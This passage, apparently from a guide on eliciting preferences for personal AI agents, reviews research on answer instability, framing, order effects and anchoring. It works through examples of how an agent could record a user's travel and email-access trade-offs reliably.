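### Telling noise from a change of mind

An answer may change because of noise, fatigue, learning or a real change in what the person wants. Each cause produces a different pattern of answers if the tester repeats the question often enough.

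- *Noise* goes in both directions and doesn't last. Two answers from the same evening differ about as often as two answers from different months, much as in Converse's political survey.
- *Fatigue* builds up during a session and is mostly gone by the next one. People answer faster and consider fewer facts towards the end.
- *Learning* causes most of its changes in the early sessions, after which the answers settle.
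- *Real change* lasts, and it also affects the answers to related questions.

Keswani and colleagues asked the same question twice in each session, which helps to separate these causes. Suppose Ines's answers to a repeated question differ 20% of the time within the same evening and 35% of the time between different weeks. Wavering within an evening accounts for 20 of those 35 points. The other 15 must come from something that changed between the weeks, though that could be her mood rather than her values. If she also departs from her usual answer more often in the second half of each session, she is probably getting tired.

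Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person deciding should do it, and rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. Among the 288 people in the analysis, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, switching between "should" and "should not". The figure ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The switches were large, averaging 3.6 points. A third round of questions can show whether such a change lasts.

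This 14% is the chance that two answers differ, so it isn't comparable with the kidney figures. If everybody were equally stable, it would correspond to a response stability of about 92%.

About a week later, 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas a third time. People who had switched between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again. If they had changed their minds for good reasons, most of their new answers should have lasted. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking it over or discussing it, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the switches. Most of the instability therefore looks like noise, at least over two weeks and for dilemmas that few people ever face.

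Patterns that are clear in a group can be very hard to detect in one person. Suppose Ines answers the same question six times, picking the direct flight the first three times and the slower one the last three. She may have changed her mind, but a person answering at random would also switch exactly once 16% of the time, because 10 of the 64 possible sequences of six answers contain exactly one switch. If the agent asked her 20 questions six times each, and she had no preference on any of them, it would see about three apparent changes of mind.

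Asking more often would reduce this problem, but some explanations predict the same choices however often the tester asks. Two of the groups in the table came to rely on fewer facts over time. They may have been tired and taken shortcuts, which would make their early answers a better guide to their values, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that repeated choices often can't show why an individual changed, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

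An interviewer can do this easily. When Ines's answer changes, the agent can show her both answers, as in Kahneman's check, and ask whether anything is different now. "My father is ill" suggests a real change, while "I'm not sure, they're about the same" suggests that the options are nearly equal to her. Her explanation isn't conclusive, because people don't always know why they answered as they did. Some of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants said they had changed their minds although their ratings had stayed the same. The agent should save her reason along with both answers, even if it decides later which answer to follow.

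### Checks for repeats, wording and order

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' replies. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should first check whether those ratings express preferences at all. Three of the checks they propose would also work in a values interview. Each calculates the share of matched questions that a person answers the same way.

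- *Repeated items.* The person answers an identical question at two different times. If the question has two options and the person's answers match only about half the time, they probably have no preference.
- *Equivalent wordings.* The person answers two questions that mean the same thing but use different words. If the answers differ, the person may be constructing a preference from whatever the wording brings to mind.
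- *Order.* The person sees the same two options in the opposite order. If the answer follows the position, the person may be making little effort or anchoring on what came first.

Requiring exact matches on a scale from 0 to 100 would be too strict, so the tester counts two scores as the same if they differ by at most, say, 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first two checks on existing ratings but report no results for order. In one dataset, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same reply to the same message at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. Some of the differences may also be reasonable, since the same words can suit one conversation better than another.

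For the wording check, they used another dataset, in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. It contained three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to be equivalent. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

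The researchers suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is realistic for someone who rates hundreds of replies, but 20 repeats would take longer than most setup conversations. Even 20 repeats would give only a rough result. If Ines's answers really match 85% of the time, the test could easily show anything from 70% to 100%. It can identify someone who answers almost at random, but it can't distinguish a fairly steady person from a very steady one. An interviewer with limited time should repeat only the few trade-offs on which the agent will act most often.

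Ghafouri and colleagues also report that discarding inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. If inconsistency were only random noise, discarding the inconsistent raters would have made little difference to the average.

The 18.6% figure calls for caution because it isn't based on repeated questions. The researchers called people inconsistent if their scores for *different* requests on the same theme, such as privacy, varied a lot compared with their scores overall. Somebody who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones would also look inconsistent on this measure. The verdicts came from simulated panels of only five raters, so some could flip by chance. The paper's appendix gives different counts: 17 requests flip when only the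 more consistent raters vote, and 11 flip when only the less consistent ones do. It doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The researchers leave open whether discarding raters would lead to better models.

A personal agent has only one user, but discarding the answers she wavers on could skew her profile in the same way. Suppose Ines always gives the same answers about saving money but wavers about when comfort is worth paying for. If the agent saves only the steady answers, her profile will make her look thriftier than she is. The profile should also record that she cares about comfort but hasn't settled how much, so that the agent can ask her.

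### How much repetition helps

Suppose that Ines answers 20 questions with two options each, and that she gives her usual answer to each of them 85% of the time. If the agent asks once, it records her usual answer with probability 0.85. If it asks on three separate days and saves the majority answer, it is right when she gives her usual answer all three times or exactly twice:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

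The same reasoning gives 0.97 for five askings.

| Times asked | Chance of recording her usual answer | Expected wrong entries out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 58% |

A single interview would therefore leave about three wrong entries in the file, with no way to tell which ones. Asking the same questions again would at least show which answers changed.

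The agent can also get the majority of three answers with fewer askings. If her first two answers match, a third can't change the majority, so the agent only needs to ask again when they differ. They differ about 26% of the time, so the 20 questions would take about 45 askings on average instead of 60.

The most doubtful assumption behind these figures is that Ines is equally steady on every question. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people's response stability on contested pairs ranged from 50% to 100%. Suppose that Ines always gives the same answer to ten of the questions but gives her usual answer to the other ten only 70% of the time. Her average is still 85%, and asking once still leaves three wrong entries. But asking three times leaves about 2.2 instead of 1.2, and asking five times leaves about 1.6 instead of 0.5. Repetition helps least when her answers are almost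 evenly split. If she gives her usual answer to a question 60% of the time, even asking five times raises the chance of recording it only to 68%, so the agent would do better to record that she has no clear preference.

The calculation also assumes that Ines's answers are independent and that her usual answer stays the same. If she simply repeats what she remembers saying on the first day, asking three times tells the agent no more than asking once. The kidney studies made such repetition less likely by shuffling the facts and hiding the repeats among dozens of other pairs. An agent that asks the same three questions every Sunday can't hide the repeats. It could change the destination and the dates while keeping the same difference in time and money, though those changes might also affect what she wants.

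Scores on a scale need a different calculation. Suppose a questionnaire measures how important security is to people, and *r* is its test-retest correlation, or reliability. If the researchers average each person's scores from *k* occasions, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average correlation of 0.66 between the first two rounds of ratings of the same dilemma. From that figure, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that averaging ratings from two occasions would give a reliability of 0.80, from three 0.85, and from five 0.91. As with the majority votes, the first repeat helps most. The formula also works for adding questions, as long as the new ones measure the same thing equally well.

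An agent also needs to know how far off one person's score might be. The typical error in a single score is the standard deviation of scores across people multiplied by √(1 − *r*). If security scores have a standard deviation of one point and *r* is 0.66, the typical error is 0.58 points. Averaging scores from three occasions divides the error by √3, reducing it to 0.34 points. If Ines scores half a point higher on family than on security after one questionnaire, her agent shouldn't be confident about which matters more to her.

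The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the true score stays the same, that each occasion is equally precise, and that the errors are independent. If people's true scores change, averaging their answers gives a value between the old score and the new one, which may not be accurate for anyone at any time.

None of this removes a bias present in every session, because averaging shrinks the random error *e* in the earlier formula *a = v + b + e* but not the bias *b*. Suppose Ines refuses 85% of the time when the agent asks whether she would pay $60 to save three hours, but keeps the faster flight 85% of the time when it asks whether she would accept three more hours to get $60 back. If the agent asks five times and always uses the first wording, most of her answers will favor the slower flight with probability 0.97. If it always uses the second wording, most will favor the faster flight with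 the same probability. Repetition makes the agent more certain in both cases, even though at least one of the two profiles is wrong.

An interviewer can expose a bias like this only by varying whatever causes it. A person in the kidney studies who always picked the patient on the left would have had a response stability of 100% if the patients had stayed in the same places. Because the researchers swapped the patients' positions at random, that person would have scored not far above 50%.

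## Wording and ordering the questions

Describing the same options differently, asking the questions in another order, and mentioning a number before asking for one can all change people's answers. Researchers have studied all three at length, but large replications found that several famous effects are much smaller than the original experiments suggested, and a few may not exist.

### Gains and losses

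A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by describing the same options differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. They told 152 students that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72%. They told another 155 students that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme.

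Each student saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of students (72 − 22) would have chosen the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each extra life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, which favors the certain option. Likewise, 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favors the gamble.

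In 2014, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the disease problem and a dozen other experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*). The framing effect was about half its original size, at 0.60 standard deviations instead of 1.13, which is a gap of a little under 30 percentage points instead of 50. The effect hardly varied between samples.

The effect is less dependable when the wording changes more. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) gave 1,000 Americans a COVID version of the problem in autumn 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points, not statistically significant. Most other researchers who tried the problem during the pandemic found a clear effect.

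Gaines also tested an obvious remedy, mentioning both the lives saved and the deaths. People who read this version chose the certain option more often than people who read either of the others. An interviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a description giving both sides is neutral, since it has its own effect on answers.

Asking people to think harder does not seem to help either. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described deaths and 32% when they described lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%. Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before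 answering. They took nearly twice as long as the rest to answer, but the framing effect was no smaller.

Another framing effect is closer to Ines's flights. Tversky and Kahneman asked people who were about to buy a $15 item and a $125 item whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $5. When the $5 came off the cheaper item, 68% said they would go, compared with 29% when it came off the more expensive one. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with updated prices and 7,228 people, and the figures were 49% and 32%. Ines might likewise accept three more hours of travel to save $60 on a $150 fare but refuse on a $900 fare. If the agent needs one price for an hour of her time, it should ask about fares like the ones she usually pays.

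An agent can guard against the effect of framing a choice as a gain or a loss by asking important questions both ways, on different days. If Ines chooses the faster flight whether the agent asks about paying $60 more for it or getting $60 back for taking the slower one, the wording probably doesn't matter much for that trade-off.

### Allowing and forbidding

An agent needs to know what it is permitted to do, and the verb used to ask about a permission can change the answer. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Refusing to allow something is logically the same as forbidding it, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

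In the 2014 replication, Klein and colleagues reported an effect three times as large as the original. If that were right, at least about two-thirds of people would neither allow the speeches nor forbid them, which is hard to believe. The analysis may have inflated the effect by comparing "yes" answers to the two questions, even though a "yes" to one means the opposite of a "yes" to the other. The original gap of 16 points is a safer guide.

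An agent that asks "Should I be forbidden from reading your bank statements?" may therefore end up with more access than one that asks "Should I be allowed to read them?" It can avoid both verbs by describing the two arrangements and asking which one Ines wants.

Some changes of verb make little difference, such as asking people which option they would reject instead of which they would choose. In 1993, Eldar Shafir asked people to decide a custody case between an average parent and one with striking strengths and weaknesses. When asked which parent should be awarded custody, 64% picked the more extreme parent, and when others were asked which should be denied it, 55% picked the same parent. If the wording had no effect, these figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to 119%. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 7,901 people, the total was 93%, a small effect in the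 opposite direction. An interviewer therefore has little reason to worry about whether to ask Ines which flight she would pick or which she would rule out.

### Earlier questions

An *order effect* is a change in answers caused by the sequence of questions or options. In a 1950 survey, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had just said whether communist countries should let American reporters in. People who have claimed a right for their own side may feel they have to grant it to the other. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, with North Korea as the other country in most samples, and found a somewhat larger effect, a gap of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points.

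Another well-known order effect did not replicate. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with their relationship correlated more strongly with their satisfaction with life when the relationship question came first (0.67, compared with 0.32). In the 2018 replication by Klein and colleagues, with 7,460 people, the correlation was 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction. Bringing a topic to mind may affect answers less than making people feel that one answer commits them to another.

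The order of questions can also affect how people judge moral dilemmas. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one version, somebody can flip a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, somebody can stop it only by pushing a hiker into its path. When the switch version came first, 24% of participants rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when the push version came first.

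Order mainly affected the switch case. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), its average rating rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. It looks as if people who had just condemned the push felt some pressure to judge the switch the same way, while approving of the switch first did much less to soften judgments of the push.

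Philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as everyone else, as they had been in the researchers' earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012). The effects were no smaller even among philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on these dilemmas before the experiment. These subgroups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result is a warning against relying on Ines's assurance that she has always known what she wants.

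The evidence that order affects general principles is weaker. In 2012, the order of the dilemmas also changed how many philosophers endorsed the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect (62% in one order, 46% in the other). In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. Order seems to affect judgments about particular cases more reliably than it affects the principles behind them. Similarly, Ines's broad values are likely to last longer than the price she puts on an hour.

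Given these results, an interviewer can take two precautions. The first is to ask about the most important trade-off before any question that could commit Ines to an answer. If the agent begins by asking about the week when her father is in hospital, she may say that money is no object, and then feel stingy when it asks about an ordinary visit. The second is to reverse the order in a later session. An experimenter can give each order to half of a large group, but an agent with one user has to use both orders with the same person, preferably far enough apart that she isn't just matching her last answer.

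### Arbitrary numbers

*Anchoring* pulls people's estimates or prices towards a number they have just considered. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. On average, the fifth of the students with the highest digits would pay $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay $16.

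The students' relative prices still made sense. Nearly all of them would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness* because an accident sets the general level of a person's prices, but the person still prices items sensibly relative to each other.

A simple model shows why this is a problem for anyone testing a profile. Let *u* be how much Ines values one thing relative to others, and let *c* be a level set by the first number she considers. The price she states is

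*a* = *c* × *u*

Suppose saving one hour has a *u* of 1, saving three hours 2.5, and saving a whole day 6. She will price them at $16, $40 and $96 if a low number comes up first and *c* is $16, or at $48, $120 and $288 if a high number comes up first and *c* is $48. Both lists have the same ratios because *c* cancels out, so an interviewer who checks whether her answers fit together will accept either one. But an agent using the first list will refuse to pay $60 more for a flight that saves three hours, while an agent using the second will buy the flight.

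Consistency within one interview is therefore weak evidence that a stated price reflects what the person values. If Ines also chooses between flights in the same session, her choices may agree with the price only because she used it to make them. The tester needs a comparison that the first starting number couldn't have affected, such as a second session with a different starting number, or flights she bought before the interview.

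Other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects as large as the one on the keyboard. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a payment for listening to unpleasant sounds. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect, with large differences between experiments.

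Incidental numbers in a question may have no effect on the answer. In one experiment, people predicted higher sales in their own region for a phone called the P97 than for one called the P17. Klein and colleagues repeated it with 6,826 people and found no clear difference. Anchors have a much stronger effect when people estimate facts they don't know, such as the height of Mount Everest, but we can learn little about values from those results.

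A number in an agent's question seems more relevant to the answer than a social security number does. If the agent asks "Would you pay $30 to save an hour?", Ines may reasonably take $30 as a typical price. Answer options can have a similar effect. In the 2014 replication, Klein and colleagues confirmed that people report watching more television when the options go up to a higher number of hours, probably because they take the middle of the range as normal.

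The safest approach is to let Ines name a figure before the agent mentions one. She may still start from a number she happened to have in mind, so for a trade-off that comes up often, the agent can ask again on another day, starting with a low figure one time and a high figure the next. If her answers are $40 and $120 for saving three hours, the agent should record that range, not the $80 average. It can then buy the faster flight when it costs less than $40 extra and the slower one when the difference is more than $120. In between, it should ask her.

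### Changing only the question

In the experiments described so far, researchers compared people's answers without knowing what those people valued. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by giving all participants the same values. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior.) Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for every move and gains points for collecting coins and reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Some earned more points in the stretch shown, while others left the vehicle better placed to reach the destination.

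The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Compared with the first question, the second produced a small but statistically significant shift towards paths with more immediate points. The third produced a smaller shift, towards well-chosen paths, that was not significant. In a follow-up with ten people per question, the vehicle could also enter tunnels that sent it to a random place. Neither new wording significantly shifted answers in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", did change answers significantly, but towards a standard that the researchers meant a different question to encourage.

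With so few participants, this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The significance tests also appear to treat each answer as a separate observation, although every participant gave dozens, so they probably overstate how certain the shifts are. Still, the follow-up shows that even researchers who choose their wording for a purpose can't be sure of its effect. An interviewer should try a new question on several people before relying on it.

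Information on the screen had a clearer effect. In another experiment, with about 40 people per group, the researchers displayed either the points each path collected or how far it fell short of the best possible play. They didn't tell participants to use these figures, but answers moved clearly towards whichever one was displayed. An agent that shows Ines the cost per hour saved next to each flight probably influences her more than it would by changing a verb in a question.

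Some of these shifts may not be distortions. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" does not mean the same as "Which path do you prefer?", and people who answer them differently may simply have understood the questions. Likewise, Ines could enjoy one flight more and think another more sensible, so an agent booking for her should ask which one to book.

### When a changed answer is not an error

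The same objection applies to wordings that look equivalent. David Mandel argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If they do, the certain option is better in the first version of the disease problem than in the second, so they are right to choose differently.

Mandel's claim doesn't seem to explain the effect. Joe and Leif (2013) tested it in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and reported that the framing effect persisted when the wording was precise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman add that if people were responding to the literal meaning, the wording should matter just as much in the second problem they read as in the first. But people's choices moved closer to an even split after they had read a similar problem with the opposite wording.

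A broader version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed in 2003 that people are more likely to call a half-filled cup "half empty" if it used to be full. A listener can therefore learn something from the wording about what came before, and it is reasonable to use that information. If the agent asks Ines whether she would "give up" some privacy, she may infer that her email is private now and that most people would want to keep it that way. Both may be true, and both are relevant to her decision.

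But if the agent picked its wording at random, the wording tells Ines nothing about her choice. She may be sensible to read meaning into it, but her answer still depends on an accident and is no safer to save. The interviewer can test whether she is making such inferences by stating the relevant facts in both wordings, including what happens now and whether she can change her mind later. If her answers then agree, the original difference probably came from what she had inferred. If they still differ, she may be reacting to the description itself.

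Sometimes even that reaction matters, because Ines may really mind losing $60 she already has more than failing to save $60. In that case, the agent's question should describe the outcome as she will experience it. The agent should ask about paying more if it will show her a fare before it buys, and about getting money back if it will rebook her after a cancellation and return the difference.

### One question in four versions

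Suppose the agent needs to know how much of Ines's email it may read. With access to her whole inbox, it can find her bookings by itself, and arranging a trip takes her 5 minutes. If it sees only the messages she forwards, arranging a trip takes her 25 minutes. The trade-off is between privacy and convenience, and the agent can describe it from either side:

- *Starting restricted:* "Suppose I see only the messages you forward, and arranging a trip takes you 25 minutes. I could read your whole inbox instead, and it would take you 5. Which arrangement would you choose?"
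- *Starting open:* "Suppose I read your whole inbox, and arranging a trip takes you 5 minutes. I could see only the messages you forward instead, and it would take you 25. Which arrangement would you choose?"

Both wordings contain the same facts, and neither uses "allow", "forbid" or "give up". The agent lists the two arrangements as answers in either order, so the two wordings make four versions of the question. Here is one possible set of results, where choosing the whole inbox scores 1 and choosing forwarded messages scores 0.

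| Version | Starting point | Listed first | Ines's choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restricted | Forwarded messages | Forwarded messages | 0 |
| 2 | Open | Whole inbox | Whole inbox | 1 |
| 3 | Restricted | Whole inbox | Forwarded messages | 0 |
| 4 | Open | Forwarded messages | Whole inbox | 1 |

The agent should begin with versions 1 and 2, on different days. If Ines tends to keep the starting arrangement or to pick the first answer listed, both habits favour forwarded messages in version 1 and the whole inbox in version 2. If her answer stays the same despite that change, the agent can save it. The agent should not begin with versions 3 and 4, because the two habits would favour opposite answers and might cancel out.

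Here her first two answers differ, so the agent asks her the other two versions to find out why. The effect of the starting point is her average score when the starting point is open minus her average when it is restricted, or 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible. The effect of order is her average when the whole inbox comes first (versions 2 and 3) minus her average when it comes second (versions 1 and 4), or 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Her answers therefore follow the starting point, and the order of the options makes no difference.

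Four answers are too few to prove this. Someone choosing at random would follow the starting point all four times in one case out of 16. Someone with a settled preference, who gave their usual answer 85% of the time whatever the wording, would do so in about 2% of cases (0.85² × 0.15²). Either way, Ines has given the agent no stable answer to act on.

The agent can now try Kahneman's check and show her the conflicting answers. If she still can't decide, an entry like this would be more useful than either answer alone:

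> Ines's preference on email access is unsettled. She was asked four times between 3 and 12 March, and each time she chose whichever option was the starting point, which was forwarded messages twice and the whole inbox twice. The order of the answers made no difference. When she was shown both choices, she could not decide between them. For now, the agent should read only forwarded messages and ask her before reading anything else.

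The temporary rule favors privacy because Ines can't undo the agent reading her email if she later decides it shouldn't have. If she instead decides that it may read everything, she will have lost only 20 minutes per trip.

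## Choosing a format that gives steadier answers

If four versions of a question have shown that Ines has no settled view on email access, she is unlikely to form one by answering a fifth. The interviewer can instead change the format: the number of sessions, what she does in them, and who else takes part.

A format can make the record of a person's values steadier by collecting enough answers that one odd day has little influence. It can also make the values themselves steadier by helping her work out what she wants. To check for that second effect, somebody has to ask her again after she has had time to forget the interview. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, most behavioral research on decisions doesn't examine whether the effects last.

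### Repeated sessions

The simplest format is to ask about the same trade-offs on several days and save the majority answer. Asking even three times makes the saved answer noticeably steadier, but there is little sign that the person's own judgments become steadier. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that many people in the ten-session kidney study changed how much weight they gave to the facts between sessions.

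The main drawback is that Ines needs the patience to come back, and anyone who doesn't come back leaves a profile based on one day. The format also fails if every session has the same bias or if she remembers her earlier answers. But it measures stability directly, while every other format needs at least one later session before anyone can tell whether it worked.

### Two methods of asking

Decision analysis is a set of techniques for splitting a hard decision into parts that people can judge separately. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, proposed using it in surveys that ask what people would pay to protect the environment. Someone asked to price a clean river has to think of everything that matters about it, weigh it all up and convert the result into dollars, which they argued is an unrealistic mental demand. Their alternative drew on *multiattribute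 utility theory*, which scores each option on each thing the person cares about, multiplies the scores by weights, and adds up the results.

Suppose that Ines cares only about fare and travel time, and that on her usual route fares run from $180 to $300 and journeys from 4 to 10 hours. The score of a flight is then

score = *w*₁ × (300 − fare) / 120 + *w*₂ × (10 − hours) / 6

where *w*₁ is the weight on the fare and *w*₂ the weight on time. The interviewer shouldn't find these weights by asking how important money is in general. Instead, Ines imagines the worst flight, which costs $300 and takes 10 hours, and says which she would improve first, the fare (to $180) or the time (to 4 hours). She picks the time, and the interviewer gives that improvement 100 points. She then says that the improvement in the fare would be worth 60. Dividing by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.375 for the fare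 and 0.625 for time.

With these weights, a five-hour flight for $260 scores 0.65 and an eight-hour flight for $200 scores 0.52, so the agent should buy the faster one. The answers also imply that six hours are worth $200 to her, or about $33 an hour, because saving six hours is worth 100 points and saving $120 is worth 60.

The weights apply only to the ranges she had in mind. Suppose fares at Christmas run from $180 to $780. If the agent keeps the old weights and stretches the fare scale to fit, it will treat six hours as worth $1,000, or $167 an hour, which is five times what she said. A profile should therefore record the price per hour, or the weights together with their ranges.

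On another day, the interviewer instead asks Ines how much cheaper the eight-hour flight would have to be for her to like it as much as the five-hour one. She says $45, which is $15 an hour. Her two answers now lead to different choices whenever a flight saves three hours and costs between $45 and $100 more. The interviewer shows her both hourly figures and a few of these flights, and asks which figure the agent should follow. She may realize that when she said $45 she was thinking of her wage and forgot that a late arrival means missing dinner with her father. If so, the agent can record $33 an hour along with that reason. If she only averages the two figures and says $24, she has given a third answer without resolving the disagreement, and the interviewer should test it on a new pair of flights.

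In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) wanted a "building code" for this kind of work. They described faults that can arise while people construct a preference and offered guidelines for reducing them. A format can reduce these faults without prescribing people's answers, just as a building code can rule out unsafe houses without prescribing which house to build.

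The case for asking in two ways is strong, since the experiments with bets showed how far two methods can disagree. Those experiments didn't show that an answer lasts once a person has resolved the disagreement. The format also takes time, and each additional concern needs its own range and weight. If the interviewer leaves out a concern, such as arriving after midnight, the weights can't correct for the omission.

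### Practice on hard trade-offs

Ines is sure about aisle seats because she has chosen them many times. Perhaps she could become equally sure about a new trade-off by practicing it. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested this with unpleasant noises because nobody would have experience choosing between them. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points, which earned money.

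The 84 students first did 20 rounds of one of four tasks. One group read descriptions of noises, and another also heard the noises. The easy-choice group picked between two noises that differed only in the money offered. The hard-choice group faced trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more money. All four groups then made the same 45 hard choices between new noises and heard each one they picked. Finally, they divided 100 points among the noises to show how much they liked each one.

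Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted these final ratings. Contradictions became clearly less common over the 45 choices in every group except the hard-choice group. Among students who had started by hearing noises without choosing, for example, the rate fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine. Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that practice on hard trade-offs had steadied preferences fastest, leaving the hard-choice group with less to learn. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly in any of their planned comparisons between groups.

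The result on confidence was clearer. Students who had practiced on easy choices felt surest about their later choices, and those who practiced on hard ones felt least sure. An interview full of easy questions could leave Ines confident in a profile she would soon contradict, so her confidence is a poor guide to which answers the agent should trust.

In another of their experiments, 39 students chose 12 times from sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. Their choices contradicted the ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time. The later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings, so they would have matched the ratings better even if the students' preferences had simply drifted throughout the session.

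Each of these experiments took place in a single sitting, so they can't show whether the effects of practice last. Simon and colleagues did check later, using a different task in which 28 students rated features of a job from −5 to 5 and then chose between two offers. One had an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid $600 less than the industry average of $40,000 and offered little vacation. The other paid $800 more than the average and offered more vacation, but had a 35-minute commute and a cubicle.

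Right after choosing, the students rated the job they chose more favorably than before, relative to the other job. A week later, their ratings did not differ significantly from their initial ratings. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shift faded within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups, but not in the group that chose the better-paid job from the original pair.

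The students' ratings of how much each aspect of a job *mattered* returned less fully to their original levels. Aspects that counted against the chosen job had an average importance of 5.7 out of 8 before the students saw the offers, 4.6 just after they chose, and 4.75 a week later. With so few students, this could be chance, and the importance of aspects in favor of the chosen job also ended lower than it began. But importance weights are what an agent would save, so an interviewer shouldn't assume that they return to their original levels.

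The two sets of experiments are compatible because they tested different things. Hoeffler and Ariely asked whether people become more consistent about a trade-off they have never made before, while Simon and colleagues asked whether a single choice shifts people's ratings towards the option they pick. Simon and colleagues expect some lasting change when the features are new to the person, as they are for a first-time parent choosing a stroller. A later article, *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some constructed preferences reported to last for years and others to fade within minutes.

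Practice can also teach people a rule for choosing rather than their own preferences. Amir and Levav's *Choice construction versus preference construction* (2008) makes this distinction in its title, and its subtitle refers to "the instability of preferences learned in context". If every practice question offers Ines a cheap slow flight, an expensive fast one and one in between, she may learn to pick the middle one every time. Her answers would be consistent, but the agent couldn't use them to choose on a day with only two flights.

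Practice is therefore most promising for trade-offs that are new to the person. A dozen hard choices take only a few minutes. The interviewer should vary the number of options and the gaps between them, then save the answer Ines gives a week later, once any temporary shift has had time to fade.

### Asking for reasons

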